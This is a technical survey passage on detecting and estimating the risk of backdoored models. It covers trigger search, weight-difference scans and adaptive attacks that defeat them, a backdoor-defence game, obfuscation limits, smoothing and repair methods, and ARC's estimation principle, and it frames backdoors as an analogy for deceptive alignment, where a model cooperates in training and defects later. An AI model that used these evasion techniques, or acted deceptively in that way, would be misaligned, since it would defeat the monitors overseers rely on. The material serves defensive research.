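An estimator of V has a catastrophe detector, which identifies the kind of behaviour to look for. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the defender this information and the model's weights, but no training data or clean model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger, but they did find general jailbreaks. That is a failure if the goal is to recover the trigger, but V does not distinguish between inputs that cause a catastrophe. Testing about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. Because the researchers had added the trigger to the list, this shows that a defender could recognise it but doesn't show that a defender would have thought to try it.

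In some models the trigger barely stood out from random tokens. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to drop its refusals, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. V for public samplers is therefore above one half even if nobody finds the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a related post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that a scan measuring how a token disrupts the link between refusals and the weights behind them recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

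Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to search for. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues used knowledge of the bad behaviour to look for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

For a public contest in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. Entrants received the complete weights and could also query the models and see their internal activity, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model, and nobody fully identified the other two, according to the organisers' results as reported in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved a much smaller warm-up model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits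 of pi, but the backdoor often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

### Reading a trigger from changes in the weights

A defender who has the original model can examine what fine-tuning changed without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares each score with the scores from several clean fine-tuned models.

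For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method ranked a token from the trigger first out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it returned "ledger", and an auditor could then test likely completions. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on large models.

The method failed against attackers who adapted to it. One attack trained the network with a penalty for leaving the trace that Khilar measures. The backdoor still worked every time, and the method recovered neither of the two triggers at any penalty strength. The trigger still ranked first in some part of every network trained this way, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, though it might also have produced more false alarms. Kaneko's theorem does not cover this attack because the penalty depends on the trigger.

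Another attack trains all but the first 13 layers on poisoned data, then adds random noise to those 13 layers, about as large as the changes ordinary fine-tuning would make. Only the labels depend on the trigger, so a defender with enough labelled examples could still learn the rule. Without examples, Khilar's method recovered none of the eight triggers hidden this way, and all eight backdoors kept working.

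## Judging a single input instead of estimating a probability

A developer who cannot estimate V may still be able to judge each input when it arrives. No one knows an efficient way to tell from the weights whether the hashed toy model has a trigger. But when someone submits s, its hash matches the stored value, so a monitor on this comparison can block the response, and using the same monitor on the control does no harm.

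If the catastrophe detector C were perfect, the developer could run it on every output and withhold the catastrophic ones. Judging inputs matters when C might fail to detect the harm, because the developer then has to notice that the model is processing an input abnormally.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and has four steps:

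1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on further inputs from D, and must then decide which pair it is.

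Here ε measures how often the two functions disagree, not an examiner's advantage. A defender who guesses is wrong half the time.

The order of the first three steps is essential. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could win by removing a backdoor that was already in f. Consider again the functions that return 1 on a single 128-bit string and 0 on all others, with uniformly random inputs. The attacker could choose the f that returns 1 on x*, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random string. The rules allow this because the two functions disagree on only two strings, one of which is x*. In both cases, the defender would receive a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input, so even with unlimited computing power it could do no better than guess.

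In the actual game, the attacker has to commit to f before the random trigger x* is drawn. The trigger is almost certainly not f's special string, so f returns 0 on it, and the attacker's only legal choice for f* is the function that returns 1 on x*. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the function it is given returns 1 on x*. On the original function f, this causes a false alarm with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

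### Defence by voting

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the lowest achievable failure rate depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The one-string functions have dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two different inputs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable failure rate is either d × ε, up to a constant factor, or one half, whichever is smaller. If d is 10⁶ and ε is 10⁻⁹, that rate is of order 10⁻³.

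The defence that achieves this uses the suspect function to train its own replacement:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them by running the suspect function.
2. From these examples alone, predict the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times. Raise the alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

The backdoored function agrees with the original almost everywhere, so at most about 20% of batches of this size include an input on which the two disagree. In all other batches, the labels match the original function's, so the prediction for x* is a prediction of the original's answer. Voting across batches keeps the few contaminated ones from deciding the outcome.

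In the numerical example, each batch contains 200 million inputs. The best general prediction method errs at most 0.5% of the time with that many examples, and the constants in the proof give an overall failure rate of at most about 1.5% after 2,000 rounds. Judging one input this way takes 400 billion runs of the suspect function, and the prediction method takes exponential time.

No defence can do much better. An attacker can choose d inputs on which the class allows every pattern of labels, give each input a probability of about ε, and label them at random. If the trigger is one of these inputs, which happens with probability about dε, the attacker flips its label. The labels are still uniformly random after the flip, so the defender can't tell from them whether one was flipped.

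This condition is hard to meet for large networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least about as large as their number of weights. With a VC dimension of 10¹², a failure rate of 10⁻³ requires ε to be around 10⁻¹⁵.

### What a fast defender can do

Replacing the slow prediction method with a fast one makes the defence fast. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast method exists for any function class that is *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. The defender labels these examples by running the model on ordinary inputs, whereas Kaneko's defender, which also relies on learning, needs labelled triggers.

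Defense does not always require learning. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f* and the defender wins. They then give each function one exceptional input with its own answer. This gives the attacker legal choices of f*, but the function's description lists the exception, as in the plain toy model, so the defender can look it up. The construction assumes that every program has access to a shared random function, and they call it somewhat contrived. They have not found a natural class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

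*Decision trees* are a more natural case in which defence is at least much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once and raise the alarm if the leaf is unusually deep.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. A leaf at depth d receives a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. So j + k must be at least 60, and one of the two leaves must be at least 30 levels deep. The attacker fixed the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the chance that the trigger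 reaches such a deep leaf there is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree. By the same bound, an alarm at depth 30 goes off for at most about one in a million ordinary inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence, because it examines how the function computes its answer to the given input. An attacker who can rearrange the computation can fool such defences. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simple formula on only one input. On random inputs, every combination of incoming values occurs at each of its gates at least one-eighth of the time, so a monitor looking for rare combinations at individual gates would not detect the exceptional input. Rewriting the formula in another form exposes the rare event, but a defender would need a way to find that form.

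### Obfuscation defeats the fast defender

Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits does noticeably better than guessing, even though the defender has both the full code and the trigger. iO hides the difference between equal-sized programs that compute the same function.

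The proof uses a *puncturable pseudorandom function*. Its outputs look random to anyone without its key K. Whoever has K can also make a punctured key, which computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input, where the output still looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. The proof compares three obfuscated programs, each with a one-bit output:

1. The original function f uses the full key K.
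2. An intermediate program uses a key punctured at x* and has the correct answer for x* written into its code. It computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The backdoored function f* is identical to the intermediate program except that it has the wrong answer for x* written in. Telling these two apart would require knowing the correct answer, which looks like a coin flip to anyone with only the punctured key.

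An efficient defender therefore cannot distinguish f with a random input from f* with its trigger. The two functions disagree on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so making ε smaller does not help the defender.

As in Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem, even the original function is an obfuscated program, which ordinary training would not produce. The proof also depends on the attacker keeping K secret. With K, the defender could compute the correct answer for x* and compare it with the program's output. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, took this as a reason to examine the training data and monitor the model during training, when the backdoor is inserted.

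### When the attacker chooses the trigger

With a monitor, the quantity that matters is the probability that the model fails and the monitor misses it, because a catastrophe now requires both. The game limits how often this happens for a random trigger, while V is defined by the worst sampler in the adversary family.

The difference can be large. If the inputs are uniformly random 128-bit strings and the monitor misses 0.1% of triggers on average, it may miss the same 0.1% every time, or about 3 × 10³⁵ strings. An adversary who knows which strings the monitor misses and can choose the trigger will choose one of them.

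The plain and hashed toy models fit the game because training draws s at random, but a sampler that holds the key does not fit it. With the signature-based backdoor, the key-holder chooses a loan application and signs it. An application drawn at random from D almost never carries a valid signature, so the second step of the game would almost never produce such a trigger.

The voting defence might still catch a signed application. Its examples would contain no valid signatures, so the replacement functions' outputs would probably not depend on that part of the input and would match the original classifier's. But the theorem does not guarantee this, since predictions that are accurate on average can be wrong on an application the attacker selected to exploit their errors.

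### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops when those cues are missing. In their analogy to backdoors, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Judging inputs as they arrive is realistic because a developer can run a monitoring system after release.

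The researchers acknowledge that the random trigger is the weak point. A deceptive model's trigger comes from its architecture and training, not from a random draw. For example, a model might change its behaviour when the year is 2032.

This makes the voting defence hard to trust. It trains replacement models on data that probably doesn't contain the trigger. But if ordinary training led one model to behave deceptively, similar training may do the same to its replacements. They would then agree with the suspect model on the trigger, and the defence would not flag it. Since the exact defence takes exponential time, developers would also have to use a fast approximation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

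Mechanistic defences may carry over better. A monitor that could recognise the step where a model detects that it is no longer in training would not depend on how the trigger arose. The decision-tree defence is one of very few examples so far, and a language model is far more complex than a tree with 1,000 leaves. Trained networks may also be unintentionally obfuscated, in an informal sense, because people cannot yet fully explain how these networks compute their answers.

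### Averaging over noise

A defender can also skip the question of whether an input is a trigger and try to give a safe answer in every case. The noise-averaging method of Goldwasser and colleagues, a form of *randomised smoothing*, does this. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1 and bell-curve noise of size σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖,

where e is about 2.718 and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. The number of noisy copies to average does not depend on the size of the input, and about 74,000 are enough to compute h̃(x) to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

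Accuracy is harder to guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. Under these assumptions, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√n to the average error, where n is the number of coordinates.

The two bounds can conflict. The key of the random Fourier backdoor has length at least 2, and σ must be about 31 to keep a shift of length 2 from moving the output by more than 0.25. With a million coordinates and L = n^(−3/4), a value the paper uses as an example, the second bound then allows the average error to grow by up to 1.9, even though the largest possible error is 2. The actual increase may be much smaller, and a developer can measure it on test data, but the theorem alone does not guarantee a useful model at that noise level.

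The guarantee covers only changes that are small relative to the noise, so it does not apply to a trigger such as a password in a prompt, which need not be a small change. A trainer who wants to control the answer to one particular input x* can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around it, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out. This region is such a small part of the input space that the model's measured accuracy barely changes, but every noisy copy of x* gets a corrupted answer, so the average of those answers is corrupted too.

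### Repair by asking random questions

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this weakness by querying the suspect model only at points that look like random draws from D. A dishonest trainer cannot corrupt the answers at many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate. The approach builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, one can pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with different values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

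For a model that should compute a nearly linear function of n inputs, uniformly distributed over a convex region, the repair works as follows:

1. Given an input x*, draw a random point x from the region.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the line that starts at x* and passes through x. The method chooses it so that x′, taken by itself, is also uniformly distributed.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
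4. Repeat and take the median, so that a few corrupted answers have no effect.

The method needs no labelled data, and its number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. However, the model must be very accurate, because extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of up to 20n. With 1,000 inputs, the model must be accurate to within 0.000005 at most points to guarantee a repaired answer within 0.1 of the truth. If the noise in the true labels is benign, an improved version reduces the factor to roughly n^0.9, or about 500 here, ignoring constants.

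Another method produces an entire clean model when the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of simple patterns in the input bits, as the outputs of shallow decision trees do. It uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their strengths from fresh labelled data. The trainer's choice among accurate models doesn't affect the list of patterns, so the new model has almost exactly the same distribution whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

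This guarantee is much stronger than the game's. In the game, the attacker chooses the function and the distribution but the trigger is random, whereas here the attacker chooses the input but doesn't control the data. The repair removes any value gap without revealing whether there was one. The total variation distance between the repaired model and one from a clean source is negligible, so even a key-holder has almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe with either model.

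The defender has to know that the correct answers have the required structure. The paper proves that no such repair can work for every distribution, so the defender must assume something about the data. A loan score might be close to linear, but nobody has identified a comparable structure in the answers that people want from a language model.

### Flagging an input or correcting the answer

A language model can answer most prompts in many acceptable ways, which affects what a defender can do. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence against malicious inputs. *Detection* must flag any input on which the model errs. *Mitigation* may either flag the input or give a correct answer of its own.

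For classification, detecting bad inputs and correcting the model's answers are equivalent. A defender who can detect bad inputs can return the model's own answer along with any flag. Conversely, a defender who can correct answers can flag every input on which the corrected answer differs from the model's. Flagging disagreements works because a classification problem has only one correct answer. If a problem has many correct answers, two good models will often disagree, and the defender would flag almost everything. The voting defence also relies on comparing answers, so it would face this problem with free-form text.

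Gluch and Goldwasser prove that the difference can be fundamental. They construct a task in which every question has a level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K, so an attacker can make it fail by feeding it its own answers for about √K rounds, or 1,000 rounds for a million examples. Encryption hides the level of the final question, so no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one. But the defender can compute on encrypted data, and needs only about √K fresh examples to find a valid answer without learning the question's level.

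The proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial. The proof also assumes an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser say that if the trainer is dishonest, detection and mitigation may not be equivalent even for classification. The result therefore does not show that anyone can correct a backdoored language model.

Experiments with extra computation when a model answers have had mixed results. According to Gluch and Goldwasser, Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when given more time to reason, although some attacks shortened the models' reasoning or diverted it. Croce and colleagues had earlier tested defences that adapt to each input, using attacks designed for those defences. None did better than a fixed model, and all needed more computation to answer.

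## Estimators that watch the model being trained

The impossibility argument limits estimators that have only the finished weights. ARC's main reply is that a developer can also observe the process that produced them. An estimator that follows this process can collect the information that went into the weights, including information that nobody could recover afterwards. It would need only the information available to the training process. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gave the cryptographic reason for this plan in June 2026. If someone can obfuscate a network, analysing its finished weights is hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to record each new structure as training adds it.

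### Random formulas and selected ones

The Alignment Research Center explains the idea with *3-SAT*, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. A formula consists of clauses, each of which lists three variables and a value, true or false, for each. An assignment of values to the variables satisfies a clause if at least one of the three has its listed value, and it satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. Suppose a model fails exactly when its input satisfies a particular formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses.

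A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a failure probability of (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. There are only about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, so a random formula of this size has 0.00002 satisfying assignments on average and almost certainly has none. The true probability for any formula is either 0 or at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the estimate is wrong for every individual formula, but it exactly equals the average over random formulas. That makes it a good *reference-class estimate*, meaning one made by treating this formula as a typical member of its class.

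Now suppose the trainer first picks a secret assignment and then keeps only clauses that this assignment satisfies. The true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 50,000 times the estimate, and anyone who knows the secret can make the model fail every time. The selection may leave traces in the formula. For example, if a variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20, and accounting for this raises the estimate about sevenfold. A careful trainer can balance the clauses so that such patterns cancel out. The estimator may then need information about how the trainer chose the clauses.

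The training process had that information. The Alignment Research Center calls this an "existence proof" that a process that uses no more compute than training can have the information a good estimate requires. The center's proposed estimator starts by treating the weights as random, which they are before training begins, and revises its estimate as training changes them.

### The matching sampling principle

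ARC has since turned this hope into a more precise conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. Let M_θ(c, x) be 1 if the model with weights θ causes a catastrophe given the context c and the random bits x, and 0 otherwise. An *explanation* π is a string that describes the structure of the model. It may be about as long as the weights and need not make sense to a person. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

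- G takes no longer than running the model about 1/ε² times.
- The average error of G over random contexts satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G is *mechanistic*.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error from running the model on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. Under the principle, reasoning from structure can therefore always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Without the contexts, π could just contain the answer.

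ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from how the model works and must never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a model on n-bit inputs always outputs 0, but the model outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that the estimator tries. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found a hundred exceptions and no structural reason for there to be more. If the model does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator can answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

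ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling on every model will do far better than sampling on highly structured models. For example, a detector might flag an output only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the whole detector would take around 10¹⁸ runs to see all three conditions hold at once.

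In this form, the principle promises only that an explanation exists. For the hashed toy model, π could contain the trigger s, which is no help to a developer who has no way to find s. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a *seed* ω into weights, where the seed holds all the random bits that training uses, such as those that set the starting weights and choose the training examples. For every T there must be an explainer E that turns the same seed into an explanation, with at most a constant times as much computation as T. The required bound now averages over seeds as well:

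E_{c,ω}[(G(T(ω), E(ω), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(ω)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,ω}[Var_x[M_{T(ω)}(c, x)]].

In practice, E would run alongside training and build the explanation as the weights change. If running E cost as much as training, the developer's computing bill would double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

### What the seed reveals about a hidden trigger

Giving the explainer the training seed solves the problem completely for the hashed toy model. Training takes s from the seed and stores only its hash, but the explainer can use the seed to compute s and include it in the explanation. The estimator then runs the model on s and detects the failure. The same approach works for signing keys, for the secret direction in a random-feature network and for the sign pattern in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction. The trainer computes each of these from random bits, and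 an explainer with the bits actually used can repeat the computation.

A dishonest trainer will not hand over the true bits. Suppose the agreed training program produces the control model by copying the first 256 bits of the seed into the weights. The trainer picks s, computes its hash, and presents the hash as the first 256 bits of the seed. The client can rerun the program on this seed and get exactly the weights the trainer delivered. An explainer that receives the false seed will describe a harmless control model.

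Adding an explainer to the estimator does not avoid the impossibility argument in this case, because the two together are one efficient algorithm that takes the weights and the claimed seed as input. The argument applies whenever no efficient algorithm can distinguish an honest pair of weights and seed from a dishonest pair. Random-feature backdoors meet this condition because the trainer can reveal all the random numbers used in training without exposing the key.

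The client also cannot rely on an explanation π supplied by the trainer, who may want to hide a key. ARC does not require the estimator to check that π is true, which is reasonable when developers run the explainer themselves. One reason for not requiring this check is that training might try many random candidates and keep one whose failure rate is high by chance. An explainer with access to the search can report this, but may have no short proof of it. ARC estimates that requiring checkable explanations would multiply the time the estimator needs by the size of θ, which is a factor of a trillion for a model with a trillion weights.

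### An honest developer with a deceptive model

ARC is mainly worried about a developer who trains a model honestly and gets a deceptive one. This developer has the true seed, the training data and every intermediate version of the weights, and nobody has built a key into the model. Winer proposes that the explainer add each fact to the explanation as the model learns it. If the model later used chemistry that no human knows to cause harm, the explanation would contain the same chemistry, so the estimator could use it to detect the danger. Winer argues that cryptography makes extracting all such facts from a finished model infeasible, but that extracting them during training seems likely to be possible.

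Even a complete record of honest training can lack the trigger. Training a model to react to the factors of RSA-2048 does not require knowing them, so the record would contain the check but not the input that passes it. The same can happen with poisoned data if an outsider publishes documents that teach a model to react to any string with a certain hash, but keeps the string private. The outsider chose that string with random bits outside the developer's seed. In both cases, an explainer could still point out the check, and the developer could remove it or report the risk as conditional on someone having an input that passes it.

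The explanation could describe the weights as a random draw from some structured distribution, which amounts to compressing them. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that this does not quite work as stated. A model might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and its behaviour would then depend on the structure of the output, which a compressed description of the weights might not capture.

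### Making the trainer prove where the random bits came from

A client who does not trust the trainer can try to control the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested several ways to do this, including having the parties generate the random numbers jointly. A standard method for two parties has three steps:

1. The trainer picks a random string and sends the client a *commitment* to it, which hides the string but prevents the trainer from changing it later.
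2. The client replies with a random string of its own.
3. The trainer combines the two strings bit by bit to get the seed, trains the model, and gives a cryptographic proof that the delivered weights are what the agreed program produces from this seed and the agreed data.

The seed is uniformly random if either party chose its string at random. In the control example, the trainer can no longer choose the 256 stored bits. It could restart whenever it dislikes the outcome, but k attempts raise the chance of any particular outcome by at most a factor of k. A trainer who knows the hashes of a trillion strings and restarts a million times has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁹ of getting one of those hashes into the weights.

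This protection lowers V, whether or not anyone can estimate V. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, the danger comes from a trainer who knows one of the matrix's many colliding patterns. A trainer who did not choose the matrix would have to search for a pattern like everyone else. Key-holding samplers then have no advantage over public ones, even though the weights look almost the same as before.

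The trainer could also run the explainer as part of the proven computation, so the client would know the explanation is genuine without seeing private training data. All of this would add to the computation needed for the proof, which already exceeds the computation needed for training. A proof also cannot rule out a trap in the agreed data, and training carried out as agreed can still produce a deceptive model.

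### How much the error bound demands

Even if the matching sampling principle is true, it may not require an estimator to notice a hidden trigger. Take a single context in which the model fails with probability p. The variance of its output is p(1 − p), and an estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p². It meets the bound if

p² ≤ ε² × p(1 − p),

which holds whenever p is at most ε²/(1 + ε²), or roughly ε².

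Suppose the budget is 10¹⁰ samples, so ε² is 10⁻¹⁰, and the model has a single 128-bit trigger. On uniformly random inputs, p is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Answering 0 gives a squared error of about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸, while the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The error is more than 10²⁸ times smaller than the bound, so an estimator can satisfy the inequality here without examining the model. Answering 0 starts to violate the inequality only when the budget reaches about 2¹²⁸ runs of the model, enough to try every input.

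An estimator that always outputs 0 is hardly mechanistic in ARC's sense, but that condition is informal. Only the inequality can be tested, and it compares estimators with sampling, which is useless for such rare events.

Because the bound averages over contexts, it also allows large errors in rare contexts. Suppose the model fails with probability 10⁻⁶ in a typical context. With the same budget, the right-hand side of the bound is about 10⁻¹⁶, so an estimator that makes no other errors can output 0 when the true value is almost 1 in about one context in 10¹⁶. If a context is 128 bits long, there can be more than 10²² such contexts, and an adversary who chooses the context would look for one of them.

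### Estimates that describe the trainer

An estimator that cannot distinguish two kinds of model can still be *calibrated*, meaning that its estimates are right on average. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a random function on N inputs that is equally likely to return 0 everywhere or to return 1 on exactly one input. If nobody can tell which kind of function it is, 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate of how often it returns 1. For an equal mixture of hashed toy models and controls, the same reasoning gives an estimated failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁹ on uniform inputs.

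Calibration works less well for V. Suppose one training pipeline in 100 plants an undetectable backdoor with V = 1, and honest models have V close to 0. Reading the weights barely changes the odds, so the calibrated answer is the same for every model:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01.

Always answering 0.01 gives an estimate that is 0.01 too high for 99 models in 100 and 0.99 too low for the other one. The mean squared error is 0.0099, only slightly lower than the 0.01 from always answering 0.

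The answer of 0.01 describes trainers and contains no information about the particular weights. If the same file came from a supplier that backdoors half of its models, the calibrated answer would be 0.5. An insurer that covers thousands of models could use such a figure, but a developer deciding about one model learns nothing beyond what it already believed about the supplier. The rate of one in 100 would have to come from audits, whistleblowers or past incidents.

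### Experiments on small language models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested estimators of rare outputs on small language models without hidden keys. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and treated one arbitrary output token, such as "tree", as the catastrophe. They chose tokens that the models produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true rates with about 4 billion runs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, usually too few for the token to appear even once.

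They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely.
- *Activation extrapolation* looks at the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rare ones. The best version splits the last layer's activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines every first part with every second part. In this way, n runs provide n² artificial examples.

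Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. This disappointed ARC, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it would be of little use against a trigger that nobody can find.

In July 2026, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu used the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method also works on internal activity. It starts from typical patterns, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter standard each round. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass in each round. For instance, if half the patterns pass in each of twenty rounds, the estimate is about one in a million.

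The best method depends on how the scoring rule weighs underestimates against overestimates. When the rule penalizes both about equally, the new method beats the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with the best of them on the two-layer model. When the rule penalizes underestimates much more, the recombination method does better than the new one because its estimates tend to be too high. Wu and Hilton's original scoring rule penalizes underestimates more, with a penalty of 6.7 points for a tenfold underestimate and only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. A developer who worries about catastrophes may well prefer such a rule, although it rewards caution as well as accuracy.

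Parulekar and Liu warn that their method can reach activity patterns that no real input produces, and that its estimates are not safety certificates. For example, the hashed toy model and its control both have a possible internal state that means "the hashes match", but only the hashed model has an input that leads to it. A method that explores internal states without checking for such an input could give both models the same estimate.

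### Random networks

ARC's strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a standard bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

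The method describes the activity in each layer by its *cumulants*, a series of statistics that begins with the averages and covariances. Later cumulants measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, through to the output, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of about n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows.

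In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. With eight hidden layers, some versions did worse than sampling. ARC also notes that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it outputs 1 only when a value exceeds a threshold, and gave their method about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 2 in a million, its typical error was less than 30% of the true value. Sampling with the same budget would have a typical error of about 1,000%, and guessing zero has an error of 100%. The method was more accurate than every alternative they tested down to probabilities of around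 2 in 100 million.

Developers could also train networks against such estimates, which might teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training. To test this, the researchers trained a small network this way to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

None of this carries over directly to a trained model. In a random network, the low-order cumulants matter most. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a hidden trigger would be an extreme case of this. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation after every training step. Wu and colleagues think that analyzing trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will probably require access to the training history or the selection process. A client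 could not trust a dishonest supplier's account of that history.

The closest ARC has come to a trained network is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last layer of weights. By the end of 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on this case but had not solved it. ARC has also opened a public contest for better estimators of random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

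### Whose inputs does the estimate cover?

All these results fix the input distribution before the estimator runs. The matching sampling principle uses uniformly random bits. ARC says that a generator can turn random bits into realistic inputs and can be treated as the first part of the model. For example, one can study a classifier of animal pictures by feeding it the output of a program that draws animals.

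This extends the principle to any distribution that a known program can sample, but V takes the worst case over many programs, including some that only an attacker can write. Even a perfect estimate for the developer's generator would not reveal failures on inputs from the attacker's. ARC's training scheme searches for bad distributions, and an explainer could also watch that search. The estimates would then cover every distribution the search reaches, but the search has no more access to an outsider's secret than the developer does.

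Hilton points out that ordinary adversarial training has the same problem, since somebody has to think of the situations in which a model might fail. An estimator may at least be able to work with a description, such as "all inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros", instead of a generator. But it may have no efficient way to tell whether any input fits the description, as with the stored values in the hashed toy model and its control.

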